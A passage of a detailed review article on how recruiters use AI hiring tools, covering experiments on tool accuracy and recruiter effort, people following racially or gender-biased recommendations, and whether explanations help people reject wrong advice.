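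The paradox disappears because the recruiter relies on the score only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, and her own investigation is right only 72% of the time. She investigates less often, but the scores she relies on are more accurate than her investigations would be. When C is 0.2, the paradox appears only if her investigations are right more than 80% of the time. If they were right 98% of the time, joint accuracy would fall from 98% with a useless tool to 94.8% with the 75% tool.

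A recruiter who knew she was only 72% accurate would investigate even less. Investigating would be worth 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52 to her, so she would do it only when the tool's confidence was below 52%. Her accuracy would then be almost the same as the tool's.

Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter who investigates always finds the right answer. He therefore also concludes that algorithm aversion improves decisions, since a recruiter who underestimates the tool investigates more often. He notes that this assumption rules out cases where the tool is more accurate than an overconfident person. This may have happened with the managers who overrode the job test.

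Other models identify different conditions under which better AI can do harm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats doing a task and checking an AI's work as separate skills. In that model, more capable AI can lower the quality of work by people who are bad at checking, because they delegate too much. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), better AI can reduce output if people decide how hard to work before seeing what the AI produces, but not if they can adjust their effort fully to its actual contribution. Recruiters can adjust only partly, because they see a recommendation without learning whether it is right. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the outcome depends on how far workers misjudge what the AI can do.

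Keeping recruiters alert also becomes more expensive as tools improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI errors become rare. Suppose a recruiter needs at least 50 cents to check a recommendation, and her employer pays her a bonus for each mistake she catches. Even if she catches every mistake, the bonus must be at least $2 with a tool that is right 75% of the time, $10 at 95% and $50 at 99%. The bonus rises because checking 100 applications takes as much work as before but corrects far fewer decisions.

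### The experiment with professional recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each had at least a year's experience and received their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus up to $20 for accuracy. They each read 44 applications for a software engineering job and could choose any number of applicants to interview.

He told the recruiters to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international OECD survey of adults' numeracy, so he knew the measured ability of every applicant, including those the recruiters rejected. But numeracy is only part of what makes a good software engineer.

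Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without a tool or with one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. In an earlier experiment, software engineers had written the programs behind the two imperfect tools. The perfect tool reported whether the applicant's numeracy score was high enough. The instructions included how accurate each recruiter's tool was.

The first 12 applications were practice, four without the tool and eight with it. Recruiters learned after each one whether they had been right. The other 32 counted towards the results and came with no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. He reports that including the 19 gives consistent results.

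The figures below add his estimated effect of each tool to the average for recruiters without one:

| Tool | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
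| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters sensibly followed the more accurate tools more often. Yet even those with the perfect tool, which the instructions described as right in more than 99% of cases, rejected about 15% of its recommendations. They relied on the tool too little, since every one of those rejections was a mistake.

Recruiters with the 75% tool made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% tool. If the two tools had the same effect on accuracy, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The margin of error runs from about two points in favor of the 85% tool to about four points in favor of the 75% tool.

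Dell'Acqua also estimated that following the 85% tool more often reduced correct decisions by 4 points, but the standard error was 8, so the true effect could easily be zero or a gain. The method assumes that the better tool changed accuracy only by making recruiters follow advice more often, but the tool also gave them better advice.

### Did the better tool reduce effort?

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds, or about 50%, longer on each application than those without a tool. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85% tool were only 1.4 seconds faster per application than those without one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference.

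The 85% tool therefore reduced effort only compared with the 75% tool. Compared with working alone, the main change was that the 75% tool slowed recruiters down. Recruiters with the 85% tool may still have read the applications a little less closely, because they must have spent some of their 18.8 seconds on the recommendation.

Recruiters had to click a button to see each part of an application, such as education, so the number of clicks measured how much they opened. It did not differ significantly between the groups. Recruiters with the 75% tool seem to have opened about the same amount of information but looked at it for longer. They may have been thinking harder or puzzling over advice they disagreed with.

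The figures for how often they followed the 75% tool are hard to reconcile with their accuracy. If "following" means that a recruiter's yes-or-no decision matched the tool's, a typical 100 recommendations would break down roughly like this:

| | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 75 right recommendations | 52 | 23 |
| 25 wrong recommendations | 1 | 24 |

Only a split close to this one gives both 53% agreement and about 75% accuracy. It would mean that recruiters caught almost all of the tool's mistakes, which is hard to believe, since they were right 72% of the time unaided. If their errors were unrelated to those of the tool, which is right 75% of the time, they would have agreed with it on about 61% of applicants without seeing its advice, more than the 53% observed.

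The same calculation for the 85% tool gives more plausible results, with recruiters following about 78% of its right recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones. Dell'Acqua may have used a different measure of how often recruiters followed the tool. He does not report it separately for right and wrong recommendations, so the experiment does not directly measure overreliance.

### Experience and learning

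Dell'Acqua attributes most of the benefit of the 75% tool to experienced recruiters. Their share of correct decisions was 3.1 percentage points higher with it than without any tool, while less experienced recruiters gained only 0.4 points. With the 85% tool, experienced recruiters gained 1.0 point and the others gained 2.5. He argues that experienced recruiters think more independently, which helps when a tool is often wrong but hurts when it is nearly always right.

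The experiment offers little support for this, though it is plausible. The difference between 3.1 and 0.4 has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment also classed recruiters as "experienced" if they agreed, after finishing the task, that they had considerable experience in the field. Recruiters who felt the session had gone well may have been more likely to agree.

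The scored applications also provide little support for Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker tool. Recruiters with that tool were 3.3 points more accurate than those without a tool in the first 16 applications and 3.1 points more accurate in the last 16. Everyone became somewhat more accurate, including the recruiters without a tool.

### Collins's criticism

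Jason Collins (2024) drew a very different lesson from the same figures in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment. He pointed out that recruiters with the 85% tool were right 74.4% of the time, when they would have been right 85% of the time by always following its advice. Recruiters with the 75% tool were right 75.4% of the time, so their changes to its advice made almost no difference overall. Collins concluded that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to make them pay more attention.

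Results from other fields fit his reading. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from experiments on people working with AI. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, the combination did worse than the AI by about half a standard deviation. When the person alone did better than the AI, the combination outperformed the person by almost as much. On average, people performed better with AI help than alone, as they appeared to do here with both imperfect tools.

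Collins was also responding to a popular account of the experiment in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. The recruiters with high-quality AI were in fact two points more accurate, although that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

The evidence that the weaker tool led to better decisions comes from the confidence-weighted score. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision on a five-point scale. Right decisions scored from 6 (no confidence) to 10 (extreme confidence), and wrong decisions scored from 5 (no confidence) down to 1 (extreme confidence). Recruiters scored about 0.2 points higher with the 75% tool (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments for experience and initial accuracy).

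Two recruiters can interview the same people and still get different scores. Suppose each is right on 24 of the 32 applications. If one is "very confident" every time and the other is "extremely confident" every time, their average scores are 7.25 and 7.75. That gap is more than twice the difference between the two tools, although neither recruiter made better decisions. A higher score can also mean that a recruiter knows which of her decisions are doubtful, which would help an employer who reviewed those cases, but it does not show that she chose better applicants.

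Dell'Acqua writes that he registered both accuracy measures before the experiment. Collins understood the confidence-based one to be the main measure of decision quality but could not check, because the registration was not yet public. Whichever measure was the main one, the difference is barely significant on one and absent on the other.

Collins also objects to how the instructions described the tools. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it had performed "very well", had made "a few" mistakes in close cases and was right in the "vast majority" of cases. Recruiters with the 75% tool read "well", "some" and "large majority" instead. Any of these differences could have affected how carefully recruiters read. Collins suspects that the percentages themselves made no difference.

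Practice would not have taught recruiters much about the tools' accuracy either. In eight practice rounds, the 85% tool would be correct about seven times and the 75% tool about six, so recruiters learned about the difference mostly from the instructions.

An employer's response would depend on which part of the instructions mattered. If recruiters slowed down because the tool really was worse, the employer would have to trade accuracy against attention. If they slowed down because of the words "some mistakes", the employer could put the same words beside the 85% tool. Collins proposed an experiment that mixes the descriptions and accuracy levels to find out which explanation is right.

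### Whether the result has held up

The paper still seems to be a working paper. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later article on AI and teamwork, cites it as a 2022 working paper, as does *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Dell'Acqua's own HBS AI Institute. The institute's article calls the results "clear and striking" but does not mention how uncertain the accuracy difference is. There appears to be no direct replication and no reply from Dell'Acqua to Collins.

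In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) recommends changing one's beliefs only slightly after a single striking experiment, until independent, pre-registered replications produce the same result. He thought the findings on time and effort were more likely to replicate than the finding on accuracy.

The closest later test comes from fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid members of the public to judge whether statements were true. Participants could look things up, and in some rounds they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

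Overall, though, seeing the AI's estimate reduced participants' effort only modestly. They consulted outside sources for 63% of statements with the estimate and 69% without it, and their average time fell from 48 to 45 seconds. Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, so the benefit of the information outweighed the loss of effort. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varied with the AI's confidence, and found no sign that making its estimates less precise would help.

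They contrast this with Dell'Acqua's experiment, where they say effort fell by nearly 40%. That matches the drop from 30.2 seconds with the 75%-accurate tool to 18.8 seconds with the 85%-accurate one. But the fact-checking figures compare AI advice with no advice, and compared with no advice, Dell'Acqua's 85% tool hardly reduced time. The two experiments therefore disagree less than the percentages suggest.

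The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made the same mistake as the recruiters with the perfect tool. When the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The two experiments are not directly comparable, though, because the fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement, and Agarwal and colleagues did not give one group a deliberately worse AI.

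### Should an employer choose the weaker tool?

At the speeds and accuracy in Dell'Acqua's experiment, a recruiter using the 75% accurate tool would take about 50 minutes to read 100 applications and would judge about 75 correctly. With the 85% accurate tool, she would take 31 minutes and judge about 74 correctly, while that tool alone would judge 85 correctly. An employer that chose the less accurate tool would pay for 19 more minutes of work to gain one correct decision, and that gain may not be real.

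The comparison with the tool alone needs more caution in ordinary hiring, because Dell'Acqua knew how accurate his tool was and his recruiters could learn nothing about applicants beyond their applications. Recruiters' attention matters more when the tool is unvalidated and they can check references. But giving them a less accurate tool is a poor way to make them attentive, because it also adds mistakes that they may not catch.

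Dell'Acqua suggests alternatives to lowering a tool's quality, such as stronger incentives, more engaging tasks and AI designed to keep people involved. Researchers have tested several such designs in experiments.

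## Do people follow recommendations that favour one race or sex?

A tool that is right 85% of the time can still make most of its mistakes about one group of applicants. In experiments, people have usually moved towards a biased tool's choices or corrected only part of its bias, although employers often expect recruiters to notice and correct it. At one Swedish company, the software's list was balanced, but the managers who chose from it rejected more of the applicants with foreign-sounding names.

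### Choosing among equally qualified applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested racially biased advice on 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant screened applicants for four vacancies. The study covered eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner, and eight poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper, which the researchers call high-status and low-status jobs.

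For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants, two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so that choosing him would show inattention. The résumés indicated race through names and affiliations, such as a post in an Asian student union.

Participants had no advice for the first vacancy. For the other three, a green tick or red cross supposedly showed whether an AI recommended each applicant, but the researchers had set the marks themselves. Neutral advice recommended one white applicant and one from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had favoured white applicants in the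 researchers' own test. Those models had favoured white applicants 61% to 84% of the time, depending on the job and the groups compared.

The researchers dropped 345 of the 2,300 screenings because the participant had chosen the unqualified applicant. They dropped another 429 because of an error in how often the advice had recommended each group. From the remaining 1,526, they estimated the probability that most of a participant's three picks were white:

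| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severely favours white applicants | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Participants chose candidates from the two groups about equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice, but biased advice shifted their choices strongly towards the group it favoured. The results did not differ significantly whether the other group was Black, Asian or Hispanic.

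When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants favoured white applicants about as often as the recommendations did. Participants could have matched this overall rate while still disagreeing with some individual recommendations.

### What "up to 90%" measures

The paper's abstract reports that people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time. The University of Washington said in its press release that under severe bias "choices followed the AI picks around 90% of the time". Because the 90% figure is a maximum, reported for severe bias, it does not show that recruiters generally follow AI nine times out of ten.

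The figure measures how often participants in the most biased condition picked mostly applicants from the favoured group. For high-status jobs, 49% of participants would have chosen mostly white applicants without advice, so the advice added about 41 percentage points. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, about 81% of those who would otherwise have chosen mostly non-white applicants switched. That is still a large effect. In the French experiment, the comparable figure was about three in ten when the algorithm recommended the weaker résumé.

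The severely biased advice recommended only two people, but participants had to choose three, so everyone had to interview at least one person with a red cross. Each group had only two qualified applicants, so a participant who avoided the unqualified man always chose two from one group and one from the other. Favouring white applicants instead of the others therefore moved one interview place from one group to the other. Across 100 high-status vacancies, with 300 interview places in total, white applicants would get about 149 places without advice and 190 with advice severely biased towards them.

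### Whether following the advice was a mistake

This experiment could not measure overreliance because none of its recommendations were clearly wrong. Wilson and colleagues had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each occupation, asked 40 people to rate them, and used the four with the most similar ratings. The histories were not perfectly matched, since each had only about five ratings. But a participant who followed the advice would generally choose as good a shortlist as one who ignored it.

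Participants also had to leave out one of four suitable people, with about a minute to read each résumé. The résumés gave them no reason to prefer one person over another, so a green tick supplied one. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can sway a choice between equally qualified applicants, but not that it will lead people to pass over a better one. Including an unqualified applicant did not test this, because the advice never recommended him.

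Most of the participants were probably not recruiters. The largest group, 39%, reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing employees, and someone can manage employees without screening résumés. Experience did not help predict participants' choices, so there is no sign that recruiters would have resisted the advice, but the study was not designed to test recruiters. The applicants were also imaginary, so participants would not have to work with the person they picked.

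The result still matters for discrimination because real recruiters often face near-ties. If 40 of 300 applicants could do a job well and the employer can interview only ten, the recruiter has to choose among suitable people. Each choice may do the employer little harm, but a tool that breaks every tie against the same group will keep that group out.

In Wilson and colleagues' study, each qualified applicant for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of an interview without AI advice, regardless of race. When the advice was severely biased towards white applicants, a white applicant's chance rose to 95% and a non-white applicant's fell to 55%. The non-white rate was 58% of the white rate, well below the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold for concern. Under moderate bias, which the researchers based on real models, the figure was 71%.

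An employer that reviewed these decisions one at a time would find nothing wrong, because everyone shortlisted was qualified. The bias would be visible only in the combined results of many vacancies.

### People who thought the advice was poor

At the end, participants rated the quality of the advice. Just over half called it good, most of the others called it fair, and only 8% called it poor. Those who called it poor still followed it. When advice for high-status jobs severely favoured non-white applicants, this group's probability of choosing mostly white applicants was about 45 percentage points lower than without advice, compared with a drop of 40 points for participants as a whole.

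This looks like reliance without trust, but the evidence comes from very few people. Eight per cent of 528 is about 42, and only about ten of them would have seen that kind of advice for that kind of job. Each participant also gave one rating for all the advice, some of which was neutral, so a low rating may have been a reaction to one vacancy out of three.

Another 15% said that the advice had not been important to their decisions. Severe bias that fitted common racial stereotypes, such as recommending white men for well-paid jobs, moved their choices by only 4 points on average. Severe bias that contradicted the stereotypes moved them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the first kind of bias was more obvious. These participants may have recognised a familiar form of discrimination and resisted it, but failed to notice an unfamiliar one. The researchers explored many possible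 influences in this part of the analysis, so the finding needs a separate test. (Some participants had also taken a test of their unconscious associations first, which may have affected their choices.)

### Copying one biased tool but not another

Researchers need a task with right answers to find out whether people follow biased advice when it is wrong. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, used short biographies that real people had published online. Participants read eight at a time and picked the four people who had a given occupation, such as the four surgeons in a group that also included four other physicians. The researchers removed the names and the sentence that stated the occupation, but words such as "she" still revealed each person's sex.

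Some participants worked alone. The others received random recommendations or recommendations from either a neural network or a simple program that weighed individual words. The screen looked the same in each case and did not explain the recommendations. Peng and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of women in the occupation whom participants correctly picked, minus the same percentage for men. A negative number means that participants missed a larger share of the women than of the men.

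| | Surgeons | Paralegals |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | −6 | +9* |
| Word-based program alone | −16* | +23* |
| People with the word-based program | −16* | +15* |
| Neural network alone | −7* | +11* |
| People with the neural network | −3 | +3 |

*Statistically significant difference between women and men.*

People who used the word-based program picked 74% of the surgeons overall, or about 66% of the women and 82% of the men. Among people who used the neural network, the difference between the sexes was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the network itself was biased.

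Depending on the occupation, participants followed 70% to 81% of the word-based program's wrong recommendations and 50% to 66% of the neural network's. They followed 56% to 67% of wrong recommendations made at random, and in most occupations they followed the network's mistakes no more often than the random ones.

Peng and colleagues suggest that people may trust a simple program more because it is easier to understand. But participants saw only the program's recommendations, so they would have had to work out its logic from those. Another possible explanation is that its mistakes looked more plausible. If a physician's biography mentions operations and hospitals, a program that counts words may classify her as a surgeon, and a hurried reader may agree. The researchers checked whether one tool's recommendations were closer than the other's to the choices of unaided people, and found no significant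 difference. However, they compared all the recommendations, not just the wrong ones.

Some of the variation may also be chance. People who received random recommendations showed a 13-point bias against women surgeons, although the random choices themselves had no significant bias. A result from one occupation is therefore not enough to conclude that neural networks protect people from bias. Peng and colleagues collected their data in 2019, and both of their tools are much simpler than the language models employers now use.

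The word-based program spread more bias than the neural network, but people were also more accurate with it. They picked 66% to 75% of the right biographies with the word-based program, compared with 61% to 70% with the neural network and 52% to 61% alone. They followed the word-based program more often, which helped them because it was usually right. An employer that compared the two tools only on recruiters' accuracy would choose the one that left them more biased.

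### Correcting scores without noticing the bias

People may resist a biased tool more easily if they can adjust its output. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 participants from German-speaking countries eight male applicants for each of two jobs, AI manager and software developer. Most participants had no experience in human resources. Names and photographs suggested that five of the applicants were German and two were Turkish. A slider beside each applicant showed a supposed algorithm's score, which participants could adjust.

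The researchers wrote the profiles in pairs of equally qualified applicants. Half of the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair, and the other half saw each Turkish applicant scored 10% lower than his German counterpart.

Participants who saw the biased scores changed them more than the other group changed theirs. The published averages imply that they narrowed the gap between German and Turkish counterparts by about four points out of 100 relative to the other group, leaving roughly half of the gap. The reduction ranged from about two points to almost seven, depending on the pair and the job.

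The software then displayed two finalists it had chosen in advance for each job. The biased version never chose a Turkish applicant. Participants were dissatisfied with 60% of the biased selections and 50% of the unbiased ones. Many people object to a tool's choices for reasons unrelated to ethnicity, so an employer could not identify a biased tool from complaints alone.

When the researchers asked directly, 54 of the 130 people who had seen biased scores said that the algorithm favoured Germans. So did 15 of the 130 who had seen unbiased scores, which suggests that some of the 54 were guessing. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report the bias. A participant could notice that two men with similar careers had different scores, and move one slider, without concluding anything about how the algorithm treated Turkish applicants.

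Recognising a bias is more useful to an employer than correcting a score. A recruiter who raises one applicant's score helps only that applicant, but if she realises that the tool underrates Turkish applicants in general, she can warn her colleagues and ask the vendor to fix the tool.

### What recruiters on a Danish job portal did

All these participants were in an experiment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Since 2023, its recruiters have started work on each vacancy with a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI. They can open the list or ignore it, then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

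Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a parity ratio, which is a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's. Suppose that the database contains 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and that recruiters contact 1,000 of the men and 813 of the women. The ratio is then 0.813. A ratio of 1 would mean equal chances. The averages over the 27 months were:

| Candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, all vacancies | 0.699 |
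| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who opened the list | 0.854 |
| – those they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – those they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

"Top picks" are the highest-ranked candidates on the list, equal in number to those the recruiter contacted. The first row therefore shows what would have happened if the AI had chosen alone.

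Recruiters' choices were less imbalanced than the AI's recommendations. For vacancies where recruiters opened the list, the AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, while the candidates recruiters took from it had a ratio of 0.791. The candidates they found by searching afterwards were even more balanced.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters decided when to open the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed. If they opened it more often for office jobs than for building work, for example, the candidates they contacted would include more women even if the AI had not influenced their choices.

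Some evidence suggests that the vacancies did differ. The full list of 100 had a ratio of 0.659 where recruiters opened it and 0.642 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 where they did not. Opening a list cannot change who is on it, so this gap of about 0.05 must come from the vacancies. It is slightly larger than the 0.041 gap (0.854 − 0.813) between recruiters who used the list and those who ignored it. Differences in the types of job could therefore explain the whole apparent benefit of combining recruiters with AI. The paper gives the gap between the two groups of recruiters as 0.063, but that is the difference between 0.813 and the 0.876 for later searches.

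The main ratio also compares candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not. A recruiter looking for electricians will contact mostly men because most electricians are men, which lowers the ratio even if she treats candidates fairly. Kaya and Bogers therefore also calculated ratios among the CVs within each of 87 job categories. Recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 85% of these categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, but 1.39 for executives and board members. Some imbalance remains after this rough adjustment for occupation, though people in the same category can still have very different qualifications.

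It is unclear how recruiters made the AI's selection more balanced. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not. But Jobindex hides each candidate's name, photograph, date of birth and gender in the search results, so recruiters would have had to guess gender from details such as previous jobs. Alternatively, the AI may have learned to favour men from older decisions, made when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Recruiters who judged the same CVs without that information may have corrected part of the bias by assessing skills and experience. That would be encouraging, but this correction would depend on what the employer hides as well as on the recruiters' care.

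### Accepting advice about some groups and not others

A recruiter's own attitudes can determine which recommendations she accepts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their research, as described by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, people were more likely to rely on an algorithm's negative assessment when it was about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A recruiter who does this will accept recommendations that reflect biases she shares with the tool, and may overrule it when it is fair.

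The hiring experiments offer only weak evidence that people's own prejudices affect whether they notice biased recommendations. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's study, people with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to report a bias towards Germans. But these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation, and the analysis included participants who had seen no biased scores. Beliefs about Turkish men as managers were not significantly related to noticing the bias.

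Wilson and colleagues' results do not fit the idea well either. For high-status jobs, severe bias in the recommendations moved participants about 41 points towards white applicants and 40 points towards other applicants. For low-status jobs, it moved them 43 points towards white applicants, against the stereotype, and only 28 points towards other applicants.

Stronger evidence of selective acceptance comes from a real employer. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional and algorithmic hiring at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using its employment records and job applications. The company wanted its staff to be more diverse, but algorithmic recruitment made them less so. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, rather than to bias in the algorithm.

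In an interview for Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, Bursell described the hiring process and its results. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, completed a questionnaire, a personality test and sometimes a problem-solving test. An algorithm then calculated how well they met the requirements and gave managers a list of qualified candidates. People with non-European-sounding names did as well on the tests as other applicants, and the list included them in proportion, but managers then rejected a disproportionate number of them. By contrast, managers invited women to interviews in proportion to their numbers on the list.

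The managers had been more inclusive when they ran the whole process themselves, so prejudice alone does not explain the change. The records do not show why they behaved differently with a list. Bursell thinks managers may create diversity in their own way in the traditional process, even if they do not always choose on merit. Managers may also have less chance to find something they like about a particular person when they get a list of qualified names than when they pick applicants themselves. The company did not randomly assign managers to a process, so other changes during the transition may have contributed.

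*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* reports an experiment with a similar result. Participants without AI advice often selected candidates whom the researchers describe as "foreign-race", but became less likely to select such a candidate when an AI recommended them. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as the reason. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, advice that favoured non-white applicants greatly increased their chances. An employer therefore cannot assume that a balanced tool, or even one that favours a minority, will lead to more balanced hiring.

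### Why people copy some biases and correct others

Whether recruiters follow a biased tool seems to depend largely on whether they have information that contradicts it. Both experiments used biased tools, but Wilson and colleagues' participants had four good résumés and no reason to think that any tick was wrong. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants could see that two applicants with similar careers had different scores, which looked like a mistake about an individual applicant.

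How people respond to the tool may matter too. A participant with a slider can mostly agree with a score and still raise it by five points. Participants who must choose three people out of five cannot compromise like this, so a small preference can decide the outcome. Time pressure probably adds to this effect. Wilson and colleagues gave participants only four minutes for each vacancy, partly to imitate the haste of real screening. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters contacted were more balanced as a group than those they only viewed, with or without the AI's list. This fits the idea that closer reading reduces bias, although recruiters had many other reasons for choosing whom to contact.

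These explanations are uncertain because the studies differed in many ways at once. Researchers could test the first by repeating Wilson and colleagues' experiment and changing only the applicants' qualifications, so that in half of the screenings an applicant from the disfavoured group was clearly better qualified. If participants still followed the advice, they would be choosing less qualified applicants as well as treating the disfavoured group unfairly.

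An employer can look for both copying and selective acceptance in its own records, without knowing who would have done the job well. It needs to know how often the tool recommends applicants from each group, and how often recruiters accept those recommendations. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and that recruiters invite only people whom the tool recommends:

| | Tool recommends | Recruiters accept | Invited | Group B's rate ÷ group A's |
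|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a biased tool | 60 from A, 40 from B | 90% of each | 54 from A, 36 from B | 0.67 |
| Selective acceptance of a balanced tool | 50 from A, 50 from B | 90% from A, 60% from B | 45 from A, 30 from B | 0.67 |

The outcome for group B relative to group A is the same in both cases. In the first, the recruiters treat the tool's recommendations for both groups alike, so a check of their overrides would find no problem, and the employer needs to fix or replace the tool. In the second, the tool would pass an audit of its recommendations, and the employer needs to find out why its recruiters reject 40% of the people the tool recommends from group B and only 10% of those from group A.

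## Do explanations help people reject wrong recommendations?

In the bias experiments, people seemed to correct a tool more readily when something on the screen contradicted it, such as different scores for two applicants with similar careers. An explanation might also expose a contradiction. If software recommends rejecting a nurse without giving a reason, the recruiter has little to check. If it adds "no current registration found", the recruiter can look at the CV, find the registration under an unusual heading and keep the applicant.

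In hiring experiments, explanations have rarely helped people reject wrong recommendations. They have sometimes led people to trust a tool more or follow it more often, but they have not reliably helped people tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Results were more promising in other tasks, where people could quickly check the evidence behind a claim.

### What an explanation has to do

The nurse stays in consideration because the explanation contains the tool's actual mistake, and the recruiter knows what a registration looks like and can check the explanation in a few seconds. An explanation can fail to help if any of these conditions is missing.

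An explanation may not reveal the error in a recommendation. Suppose a hospital ward needs someone for night shifts, but the tool ignores this and recommends an applicant who cannot work nights. It lists her experience, qualifications and languages as reasons. The reasons are all true, so a recruiter who checks each one will find nothing wrong.

The recruiter may also misread the explanation. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a recreation of a real vendor's applicant-ranking screen. Each manager then saw a second version with one of three additions: the features that most influenced the ranking, "what if?" statements about what would change it, or the general ranking criteria. All three raised the managers' ratings of the screen, which covered trust, clarity and usefulness, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

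Kalff and Simbeck also asked managers five factual questions about what each screen showed, and the additions mostly did not improve their answers. Managers who rated their AI knowledge as low averaged 2.9 correct answers without the "what if?" statements and 2.4 with them. Those who rated their knowledge as high improved from 2.0 to 3.4 when they saw the influential features, but their starting score was unusually low, so some of the improvement may be a return to normal.

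Finally, earlier research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation that takes two minutes to verify is little help to a recruiter who could read the whole CV in that time.

### More trust, more reliance or better judgement

As in the earlier worked example, a recruiter can make more correct decisions just by following a mostly accurate tool more often. An explanation can therefore seem to help when it has only raised her trust or reliance, without making her better at telling right advice from wrong.

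Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a benefit of roughly this kind in an experiment on used cars. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw written explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
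| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right decisions overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The rise in correct decisions just passed the preregistered significance test. It came entirely from participants following correct advice more often. They rejected wrong advice slightly less often, which could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that explanations are supposed to bring. Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation.

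Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants how the AI had judged each car from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. They followed correct advice more often than people who saw only the overall verdict, but rejected less of the wrong advice (36% compared with 42%). They were more willing to follow the AI when its two partial judgements agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the judgements agreed or conflicted. When the partial judgements conflicted, participants' decisions did not change.

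A recruiter could make the same mistake with a tool that shows separate scores for the CV and the interview. Agreement between the two scores is good evidence if they are based on independent information about the applicant, but much weaker evidence if the same fluent phrases raise both.

### Explaining right and wrong advice about CVs

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in hiring, reported in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. In five online experiments, 1,403 people played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They compared 16 two-page CVs with a list of criteria and marked each applicant suitable or unsuitable. The researchers had written the CVs so that half met the criteria and half did not, so every decision had a right answer.

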